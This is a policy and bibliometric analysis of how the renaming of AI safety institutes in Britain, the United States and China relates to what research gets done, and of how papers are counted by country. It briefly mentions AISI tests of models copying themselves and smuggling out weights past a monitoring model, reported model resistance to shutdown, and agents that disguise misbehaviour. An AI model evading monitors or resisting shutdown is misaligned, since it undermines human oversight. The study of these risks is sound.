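### What the British institute studied afterwards

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk. The next table classifies them by problem code.

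| Area | What the institute wants to know | Main code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Whether models can help attackers break into computer systems | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | None |
| Dual-use science | Whether models with advanced scientific skills could help people cause harm | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | None |
| Criminal misuse | Whether models comply with requests for help with crime | Content safety and fairness | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities |
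| Autonomous systems | Whether models can get around the controls on them | Monitoring, oversight and correction | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities |
| Societal resilience | How widespread use of AI affects the economy and society | None | None |
| Human influence | Whether models can manipulate or deceive people | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | None |

Five of the six areas involve evaluating dangerous capabilities, and none has the security of AI systems as its main or second code. The word "security" in the institute's name refers to national security, whereas engineers such as Avizienis and colleagues use it to mean keeping intruders out of a system. A coder who relied on the name would therefore miscode most of the work.

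Criminal misuse is the most debatable case. The institute compiled requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, sent them to various models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The main code reflects that this mostly measures whether a model produces unlawful output. A coder who gave more weight to the institute's interest in how much models help criminals could reverse the two codes.

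The work on autonomous systems is plainly about loss of control. The team built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of its tests, a model has to smuggle out model weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model catching it. In his letter, Kyle had left room for this research by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

The institute's programme is also broader than its name suggests. Its work on societal resilience is hard to describe as security, and its research on human influence is close to the study of disinformation. In October 2026 the institute's homepage still featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people.

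Paper counts will miss some of the institute's work. Its agenda gives no details of the research on dual-use science, and the institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods because they are sensitive. If the change of name led to more secret work, the published papers could make the institute look less concerned with weapons than it is.

### An alignment fund at a security institute

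Alignment research is the strongest evidence that the word "security" didn't displace other problems. On 30 July 2025, less than six months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised more than £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million each. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) announced the first 60 projects and put the total at £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per project.

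The fund supports research on keeping AI systems working toward people's goals as they become more capable, and on keeping them transparent and responsive to oversight. Its primary code is specifying goals and values, and its secondary code is monitoring, oversight and correction. A keyword search would not have helped with the coding, because the press release uses terms ranging from alignment to "more reliable, more trustworthy" AI and "safe, controllable AI".

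The £27 million reflects the priorities of Britain and its partners, which at the launch included Canada's institute, the American companies Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences. An analyst would need to know what each partner contributed to work out what the British government chose to pay for.

The institute's staff fitted alignment under the new name by describing it as a security problem. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes the team's subject as risks to "safety and security" from AI systems that pursue harmful courses of action outside human control. The team planned to turn the gaps in current methods into well-defined problems in existing fields, so that specialists could work on them. This approach recruits specialists by describing technical problems in their terms, and doesn't depend on the word used in policy.

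The institute's name gave no reason to expect the alignment fund, but it is less clear whether alignment was new to the institute in 2025. Job adverts from 2024 could settle this by showing whether it was already hiring alignment researchers. If it was, the fund expanded existing work. If not, the institute took up alignment after adopting a name that suggested a different focus.

### Changes of government in Britain

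Britain's renaming is a fairly clean test, but less than a year earlier, in the July 2024 general election, Labour replaced the Conservatives who had founded the institute. A change in the institute's work during 2024 could therefore reflect the new ministers' priorities. Kyle also announced the new name only days after a summit in Paris where, according to Singer and colleagues, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". British ministers may have chosen a name that the US government would like better, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

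The year after the renaming is simpler to analyse because the larger reorganisation came later. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Extending the comparison to the end of 2026 would mix the effects of the new name with those of the move.

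The institute's mission stayed nearly the same through these changes. In its 2025 agenda, the institute described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI, without using the word "safety" or "security". The AI Security Institute still uses that description after its move.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, part of it for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory's work fits none of the eight codes because its purpose isn't to make AI systems safer. Analysts who search British budgets for AI and biological risk will need to separate such work from AI safety research.

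Burnham then added a third word, "control", to British policy when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that people had to remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the first of his four proposed guardrails as being that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This guardrail covers both specifying goals and oversight, so "control" has about as broad a meaning in Britain as it does at DARPA.

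Burnham's speech is a clear case of researchers supplying the word "control". The day before, the institute wrote to warn him that AI might advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Burnham read from the letter and said his intervention had come partly from the institute. The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

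The institute had listed control as a research area months before Burnham's speech. Its study *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* came out in December 2026, within days of the speech, so the research must have begun earlier. Dating British research on control from the speech would therefore reverse cause and effect.

### The United States: three changes in fifteen months

In the United States, the terms for the institute's partners changed before its name did. The US AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other bodies, whose members sign a research agreement with NIST. In March 2025, NIST sent out a revised agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from what it asked of members. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, but the consortium kept "safety" in its name until 29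 May 2026.

The AI Safety Institute Consortium kept its name for 14 months after its membership agreement no longer included a request for AI safety. An analyst who used the consortium's name to date the change would therefore put 14 months of work under the new terms into the "before" group.

The order of events also helps to separate the effects of the new name from those of the change of government. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours, and the institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. The institute kept its old name for another four months. Whatever changed in that period, including the research agreement, can't have been an effect of the new name.

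| Body | Ended | Continued | Began |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute, now CAISI | Its stated role as a safety institute | Its place within NIST, testing with AI companies, and work on cyber, biological and chemical risks | Assessment of foreign influence through rival countries' AI |
| The consortium | Requests for work on AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness | Some earlier projects, and members who accept the new scope | Support for AI in scientific research and promotion of American AI |

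Observers disagreed about what the change meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents it as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) calls it a pivot from reducing long-term risks to valuing innovation and speed above all.

The list of risks supports the first view. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that CAISI would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Singer and colleagues describe the American and British safety institutes as testing for much the same biological and cyber capabilities. NIST (2025) also planned to make CAISI the main contact for companies that want the government to test their systems.

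Lutnick's tone supports the second. The headline of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) includes "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive quotes Lutnick's complaint that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A statement like that can affect which companies cooperate and who applies for jobs, even if the tests stay the same.

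"Demonstrable" may be the most important word in Lutnick's statement. A strict official could use it to rule out research on how a future system might escape control, arguing that nobody can demonstrate a harm that hasn't happened. A more generous official could allow that research, citing recent tests in which models resisted shutdown. CAISI's research agenda and job adverts would show which reading its managers adopted.

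The new task of looking for foreign influence is hard to classify without seeing the tests. Checking a Chinese chatbot for propaganda belongs under content safety and fairness, while looking for a hidden backdoor belongs under adversarial robustness or security, depending on how the attacker inserted it. *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, a page on the reference site Longterm Wiki, lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including ones for agent security, cyber, and chemical and biological risks. If the list is right, CAISI studies much the same problems as the British institute seems to, though its name contains neither "safety" nor "security".

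Another check would be to compare CAISI's budget and headcount before and after June 2025, since a team can keep its title and lose most of its people. But American science faced deep cuts that year, so a smaller programme would be weak evidence that the new name had an effect.

### The renamed consortium

The consortium changed more than the institute did. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), it now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its aims of helping scientists use AI and promoting American technology fit none of the eight codes. The six new task groups are closer to the old subject. One is working on a draft standard for testing and verifying AI systems, and another on ways to annotate AI risks. In its announcement, NIST describes the change as a broadening that continues some of the earlier work.

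The old consortium had more than 280 member organisations, according to NIST's official notice. They don't have to reapply, but MeriTalk reports that they must sign an amendment accepting the new scope. The consortium could therefore be a better test than CAISI, because an analyst can compare the members who signed, those who left and those who joined. If most of the fairness researchers left, that would suggest the new scope had excluded them. If they signed and carried on as before, the new scope would look more like relabelling.

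### The international network

The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to December 2025, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirms it.

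Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the network set out to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks of advanced AI, and "suggest solutions". According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has since refocused on the science behind evaluating AI. The network later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, which the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

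The charter therefore narrowed from risks and their solutions to measurement. Evaluation remains, but most of the other codes have a smaller place. The network mainly coordinates its members, and the members do the research, so a narrower charter need not change what any of them studies. When the network changed its name, the British institute took over as coordinator. The institute was choosing which alignment projects to fund at the time.

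The new name also has a mundane explanation. By December 2025 neither the British nor the American member was still called a safety institute, so the old name no longer fitted.

The network's funding and leadership also changed. The United States was its first chair and had committed $11 million to it. Singer and colleagues warned that $3.8 million of this was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled. If the network now funds less research on solutions, the loss of that money, about a third of the American commitment, is at least as likely a cause as the change of name.

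### China: a charter without a budget

China wasn't among the network's founding members. In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris summit and presented it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. CnAISDA is an example of a charter with little research money behind it, though not of a change of name.

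DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members of CnAISDA, all existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a platform for engaging with other countries, not yet set up to do significant research or evaluations of its own.

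The association's website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for an international audience. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be meant to stress safety abroad and development at home. The theory is plausible, though the organisers weren't consistent. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an English account of the launch from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, puts development first.

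Singer and colleagues print the Chinese and English versions of the text that CnAISDA presented in Paris, and the English is more specific in at least two places. It proposes early warning "thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, whereas the Chinese proposes only early warning (预警). Thresholds would require researchers to measure capabilities, but an official could issue a warning without measuring anything. The English also mentions the manipulation of public opinion, while the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information.

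A coder reading the English text would probably choose the evaluation of dangerous capabilities as CnAISDA's main code. That code would have almost no weight if codes were weighted by the association's own money and staff. Several members run such evaluations, such as Shanghai AI Lab with SALAD-Bench, but they were doing so before the association existed. Crediting CnAISDA with its members' papers would make it look like one of the largest safety institutes in the world.

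CnAISDA could still affect research through its members. Singer and colleagues expect its influence to come from the standing it gives to experts, such as Andrew Yao, who worry about catastrophic risks and whose advice the government listens to. If those experts persuade a ministry to fund new work, the evidence will appear in the ministry's funding guides and the members' grants, so an analyst who read only CnAISDA's charter would miss it.

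## Counting papers by problem instead of by label

Papers are better evidence of what researchers did than grants and charters, which show what governments asked for. Papers are also often public when grant records aren't. Before counting them, an analyst has to decide which papers belong to the field and which problem each one addresses, and the terms used in policy can distort both decisions.

### How ETO decides what counts

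The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, publishes counts of AI safety papers by country. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real use, with as few harmful side effects as possible, and it counts a paper only if safety is the main subject. The definition excludes most privacy research, as well as research that uses AI to solve a safety problem elsewhere, such as preventing crime. It is otherwise deliberately broad, and would include a proof that a car will brake in time, a study of biased loan decisions and a method for teaching a model human values.

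ETO's database has over 280 million articles, so the team trained software to imitate its staff, as ETO's *Documentation* explains. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers contributed to a second, independent marking of 256 articles. The two markings agreed 75% of the time, which is modest because random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time.

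The team then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article is about safety. A rule might, for instance, mark an article as safety research whenever its abstract contains "adversarial example". ETO tested the rules on part of its data and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. Of the final 83 rules, 69 look for keywords, patterns of text or publication dates, and the other 14 use groups of similarly worded articles. The team used the rules' combined guesses to give provisional labels to thousands of articles, most of which nobody had read, and trained a statistical model on those labels. ETO then ran the model on the AI articles in its database that have an English title or abstract.

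In a final check against staff labels, 73% of the articles the model flagged were relevant, and it found 80% of all the relevant articles. So for every 100 articles it flags, about 73 are relevant, and it misses about 18 other relevant ones. These errors nearly cancel in a total, because the model counts 100 articles where there should be about 91. They may not cancel for a single country or problem, and ETO gives only one set of rates. The test articles came partly from conferences and workshops known for safety work, so false alarms are probably more common across AI as a whole, where safety papers are rare.

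### When keywords help to define the field

A test of whether policy words change research is circular if keywords define the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 papers a year study how to interrupt an AI agent. A classifier recognises 90% of those that use the word "controllable" and 50% of those that don't. If 20 papers use the word before a new policy, the classifier finds 58 of the 100 (18 + 40). If 80 use it afterwards, it finds 82 (72 + 10). A chart of these counts would show 41% growth in safety research, although the research itself had not changed.

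ETO's model is less crude than this because it combines many clues, but its accuracy figures don't show how much a change in vocabulary would affect the counts. The rules based on dates could also inflate the growth ETO measures, if they treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety.

The vocabulary used within a subject can change. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) grouped papers by which other papers they cite, then looked for 13 terms from NIST's guide, such as "robustness" and "security". In the years after about 2017, the share of papers with at least one of these terms in the title or abstract rose from 25% to 57% in the group on adversarial attacks and from 42% to 63% in the group on explainable AI. A keyword search would therefore have exaggerated the growth of research on adversarial attacks by a factor of about 2.3.

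Some of the rise may reflect a real change in what the papers studied, because "robustness" is a technical term as well as a policy word. But NIST's list can't have caused the rise, since the papers date from 2010 to 2021 and the list was published in 2023.

Keyword searches also return many papers that aren't about AI safety. Toney and Probasco's terms matched 322,209 papers, or 14% of all AI papers, whereas ETO puts safety research at about 2%. An earlier CSET study found that a significant minority of papers mentioning reliability are about using AI to make something else more reliable. Some papers that mention safety are about checking whether cyclists wear helmets.

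Grouping papers by citation avoids much of this, because researchers who adopt a new label usually go on citing the same earlier work. But the groups can change. CSET redrew its map of research in August 2021, so an analyst who wants to follow a group over time should keep a copy of its original boundaries.

Another option is to have a language model read each abstract and apply a written definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) did this for 69,290 conference papers and describe the definitions as their main design decision. Their safety category covers highly capable systems, with separate categories for ethics and for the reliability of narrower systems. By that definition, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A country's rank can depend on the definition, because ETO would count a German team that verifies train software under safety, while Silva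 and Oduro would put the same team under reliability.

Labels can mislead even within a narrow definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, found 2,328 safety papers, only nine of them in the category "control". Another 53 were on monitoring and 164 on scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. All three categories fit mainly under this report's code for monitoring, oversight and correction, which would give 226 papers instead of nine. A strict coder might move many of the scalable oversight papers to the code for specifying goals, because they are about training, but at least 62 papers would remain.

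### National output from 2019 to 2024

The table gives ETO's current figures for six countries. The last column divides each country's highly cited articles by its total.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Share of world | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as share of country's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 916 | 14% |
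| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 100 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 230 | 19% |

ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the online tool with these figures, defines highly cited articles as the 10% with the most citations in each year. The shares imply about 5,500 such articles in a field of about 56,000, so ETO must take the top 10% of safety articles rather than of all scientific articles. A country with an average citation record would therefore have about 10% of its articles in the group. The United States has 13.9% and China 13.5%, so both are above average, with a negligible difference between them.

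American articles, however, average 48 citations and Chinese articles 36. Much of that gap may be due to age, because China's output grew so fast that its typical article is newer and has had less time to be cited. Ranking articles against others from the same year largely removes this disadvantage.

These figures end before the American, British and Chinese changes in vocabulary in 2025, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show the effects of those changes. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be incomplete, so the growth figures are probably a little low.

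### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, American authors contributed to 40% of the articles. The figure was 30% a year later in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, and is now 21%. The next table estimates the number of articles by multiplying the shares by the totals. In the last row, the world total is also an estimate, but the national counts are ETO's own.

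| Years covered | Articles worldwide | US share | US articles | China's share | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% | about 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% | about 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

Between the last two releases, ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024. American output was growing, so the American count should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700. The first release is also hard to reconcile with the current data. It had about 12,000 American articles for 2017 to 2022. If American output rose steadily from 2019 to 2024, the current data contain about 7,100 for 2019 to 2022. For both counts to be right, American researchers would have had to publish about 4,900 safety articles in 2017 and 2018, or about 2,450 a year, and then only about 1,500 in 2019, which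 is very unlikely in a field that was growing quickly.

A sizeable part of the fall must therefore come from changes in method. The most likely cause is that ETO rebuilt the software that matches authors to organisations and countries. ETO described this change in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* and warned that it would lower some counts. The current figures use the new matching, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of its publications. That probably matters less here, because ETO found the loss was fairly even across regions.

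Some of the fall is real, though. American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in ETO's top ten, and Chinese output rose 2.8 times relative to American output between 2019 and 2024. The published figures don't allow an exact split between the effects of slower growth and the change in matching, which would require applying the old and new matching to the same years. A chart combining the three releases would therefore show a decline partly caused by a software update, which an analyst could mistake for the effect of a policy.

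### A specialisation index

Total output doesn't show which problems a country favours. Economists measure this with an index called revealed comparative advantage, which Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, apply to AI research. For a problem within AI safety, it is

*Index = (country's papers on the problem ÷ country's safety papers) ÷ (world's papers on the problem ÷ world's safety papers)*

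An index of 1 means that the country devotes the same share of its safety research to the problem as the world does, and an index of 2 means that it devotes twice that share. A small country can have a higher index than a large one even if it publishes fewer papers. Dividing the country's share of the world's papers on the problem by its share of the world's safety papers gives the same index, so it can also be calculated from published percentages.

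No recent study appears to give counts by country for all eight problem codes, but partial data exist. ETO's *adversarial machine learning* page, which corresponds roughly to the code for adversarial robustness, shows 8,984 articles from China (27% of the world total) and 6,064 from the United States (18%). Dividing each country's share of these articles by its share of safety research gives an index of about 2.2 for China (27 ÷ 12), 0.9 for the United States (18 ÷ 21), 1 for Britain and 0.6 for Germany.

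China's apparently strong specialisation in adversarial machine learning needs correcting because ETO's category for it extends beyond AI safety. China has more articles in that category than in AI safety as a whole. The category may include generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing images that has nothing to do with attackers. That could also explain why American output in the category fell by 9% while American safety research grew.

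The choice of baseline matters even more. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, China had 25% of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and the United States had 18%. Against those shares, China's index for adversarial machine learning is only 1.1 and the American index is 1.0. The years don't match exactly, but China seems to study adversarial machine learning roughly in proportion to its overall AI output. Its index of 2.2 is high mostly because so little of the other safety research, as ETO defines it, comes from China.

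Better data exist for fairness. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (*Whose fairness?*, 2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias into five topics by hand and reported the country of each first author. Of these papers, 51 (7.4%) had a first author at a Chinese institution. The table gives China's paper count and index for each topic, calculated from the published percentages.

| Topic | Papers worldwide | Papers with a first author in China | China's index |
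|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness methods | 319 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Health and clinical AI | 115 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Language models | 151 | 26 | 2.3 |
| Recommender systems | 69 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Graph-based methods | 38 | 4 | 1.4 |

For general fairness methods, the index is 1.2 for the United States and 1.3 for both Britain and Germany. Chinese researchers seem to study bias in particular kinds of product much more than general definitions of fairness. All five topics fall under content safety and fairness, so an index for that code alone would not have shown the difference.

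Some of these numbers are very small. If two of the four Chinese papers on graph-based methods had listed a first author in another country, the index would have dropped from 1.4 to 0.7. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) has the same weakness. It sorts papers by the kinds of system the Act regulates, and it found seven papers on predictive policing from England, seven from the United States and four from China.

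An analyst could fill in the other codes with a free dataset. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a file that flags AI safety articles in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. The analyst would draw a random sample for each country and one for the world, remove the policy words, and code each paper by problem. The samples would have to be large. With 300 papers in each, a country that gives a problem the same share as the world does, say 10%, could easily get an index from 0.6 to 1.6 by chance. With 1,000 papers, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.3. The security of AI systems and tests of dangerous capabilities would need a separate search, because they are largely outside ETO's definition.

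### What countries specialised in before the policies

The clearest comparison of research on safety problems by region is a few years old. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used keywords to find groups of papers linked by citations, then read samples and discarded groups where less than 40% of the papers were relevant. Eight groups remained, with 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn its goals from people). The United States led in all three areas. The European Union was a close second in interpretability and China was well behind, but China's output in robustness was growing rapidly.

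This supplies part of the missing baseline for Europe. The groups come from a map that CSET replaced in August 2021, two months before the Commission's call on trustworthy AI closed, so Europe was already strong in interpretability before the nine projects began. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged this work, because people expected the law to give users a right to have automated decisions explained. If so, European researchers were responding to a possible legal duty and began before the expert group chose the word "trustworthy" in 2018.

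China's interest in robustness may have an older technical origin. Zhou and colleagues sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and calculated the index for six countries. China specialised mainly in computer vision and classical statistical methods, the United States in a wide range of topics including language and robotics, and Japan in robotics. Countries were more likely to take up a new speciality if they were already strong in topics that researchers often study alongside it. China already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, and the classic attacks on AI systems use altered photographs, so Chinese vision researchers could have moved into adversarial robustness without policy encouragement.

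More recent work on language models also shows much overlap between countries. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, compared the ten largest topics in the United States, China and Britain. Reasoning, efficient adaptation and reducing hallucination were prominent in all three, though China put more emphasis on models that combine images with text. The topics come from automatic grouping and only a few concern safety, so the study is better evidence about AI research in general than about the eight codes.

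### Language, co-authorship, companies and preprints

ETO's Almanac excludes articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. ETO has also lost access to much of the Chinese-language data it once used, so its Chinese total is best read as a minimum. The loss may be small for internationally popular topics. When Toner and Acharya repeated their search with Chinese translations of their keywords, they found no additional groups of papers. But they were translating American terms, so the check could have missed papers by engineers who write about *kekong* ("controllable") systems and cite mainly one another. A Chinese article with an English abstract can enter the count, but the classifier works from a translation, where *anquan* may appear as either "safety" or "security".

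The method of counting co-authored papers can change how countries rank. ETO gives every country on a paper one full count, so a paper with authors in Texas and Tokyo adds one to both the American and the Japanese totals. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, divides the credit by each country's share of authors. A paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as four sixths of a paper for the United States and one sixth for each of the others. In Shrestha and colleagues' data, Britain leads China by 79 papers to 60 if every author's country counts, but trails by 47 to 51 if only the first author's does.

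Full counting also makes countries that work together look more alike. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017. A joint paper written for a Chinese grant would also raise the American count for the problem it studies, which could hide a difference between the two governments' priorities.

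Multinational companies also make it harder to assign papers to countries. ETO assigns a paper to the country of the organisation its authors list, and its table of companies places Microsoft in the United States. If the software matches Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to the parent company, ETO could count a paper as American that Concordia AI counts as Chinese. The effect on national totals is limited, because the six American companies in ETO's top ten account for at most 11% of American safety articles. It could be much larger for a problem studied mainly by companies. Companies also contribute to many papers that they don't lead. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found Google DeepMind authors on 107 papers, but the company led only 42 of them.

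Counts from different sources are hard to compare because only some include preprints, which researchers post before peer review. ETO includes them, whereas Silva and Oduro, like *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, count only papers that conferences accepted. A conference count therefore misses much of the work by people who publish mainly preprints, reports or blog posts, as is common in AI safety. ETO merges versions of a paper that share details such as the title, abstract or references, but may count a paper twice if all of these changed before publication. It gives merged versions the earliest date, which is better for testing a policy's effect because a preprint posted just before an announcement could otherwise appear in the data as a paper published after it.

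## Separating the effect of a word from money, companies and events

Counting papers can show that research on a problem grew after a government changed its vocabulary, but not that the change caused the growth. New AI models, companies, charities and international groups of experts also influence what researchers study. Some of them influence governments too, so a policy word and a research topic can become popular together without either causing the other.

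### New models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI agents spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Researchers in every country got new systems to study at about the same time.

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose almost as abruptly, from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, while research on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) grew steadily. Khanbayov and Kurban make no claim about causes, but a new technology is much more likely than any government's policy to have caused such a fast change at five international conferences.

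Some of the jump may come from researchers relabeling their work. Xia and colleagues used a language model to judge whether papers at 77 conferences were about language models, whatever words the papers used. Their count rose by 90% from 2022 to 2023, while the keyword count rose by more than 170%. The two counts cover different conferences, but the keyword count probably missed many papers on older models such as BERT. Researchers can evidently change their vocabulary quickly without a government asking them to.

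Safety research jumped about a year later. Silva and Oduro found 160 safety papers (1.5% of the total) at the 2023 conferences and 580 (4.0%) in 2024. Authors usually submit about half a year before a conference, so they wrote most of the 2024 papers after ChatGPT came out and before the American and British governments changed their vocabulary in 2025. The timing also fits the AI safety summit of November 2023. But politicians held that summit partly because chatbots had alarmed them, so the summit and the papers may share a cause.

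The amount of growth to explain depends on how one defines safety research. *Brainrot* (2026), which evidently defines it more broadly, reports that it made up about 9% of papers at top venues in 2022 and 12% in 2025. Over the same years, the share on generative AI rose from 15% to about half. On these figures, researchers changed the kind of system they studied far more than the amount of safety research they did.

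Fairness was also declining as a share of research on language models' limitations before American policy turned against it. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of this research, found that the share on bias and fairness fell after mid-2023, while the shares on hallucination and alignment rose and then levelled off. An analyst who compared 2024 with 2026 could mistake the later part of this decline for an effect of NSF's grant cancellations in 2025. The decline may be specific to language models, because ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers in Silva and Oduro's data, and fairness was the largest topic among them.

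A more recent example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that *AI Safety in China #26* credits with making agent safety a national concern in China. Cybersecurity authorities, senior officials and researchers all responded to it. Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group published a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an auditing tool. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a wave of Chinese papers on agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misbehaviour as legitimate. If officials and researchers were reacting to the same software, agent papers that appeared after the government's May 2026 guidelines are weak evidence that the guidelines influenced research.

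*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes AI research as moving towards "safety and controllability" between 2020 and 2025, along with agents and systems that combine text with images. Chinese work on controllable AI would have to grow faster than this worldwide trend to suggest that the policy word had an effect.

### Companies

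*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Each had an author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. For most results, the study divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

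About 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were on safety. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left ethics and bias almost entirely to the universities.

Neither group paid much attention to what happens after release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. On misinformation, the companies published the equivalent of eight papers and the universities 53. On behavioural risks, such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user), the companies published six and the universities 16. None of those papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

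The companies had much more influence than their number of papers suggests. They published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities but received about 120,000 citations, compared with the universities' 79,000. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Researchers may cite a paper only to identify the model they tested, so these numbers may overstate how much companies determine what others study. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few joint papers between the companies and universities, though researchers often move between them.

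Companies can also limit what outsiders study because they hold the records of how people use their products. A ministry could fund research on how chatbots influence their users, but the researchers would still need companies to share the conversations.

In 2023 the US government's list of what makes AI trustworthy included fairness but not specifying goals, while the companies were moving towards alignment and away from bias. A national total that combines company and university papers could therefore hide an effect of the government's wording on researchers who depend on grants. It is better to count the two groups separately.

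Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to an ideology of existential risk, but they don't test either explanation. They also note that company publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons. A topic could therefore disappear from a company's papers while its staff continue to study it.

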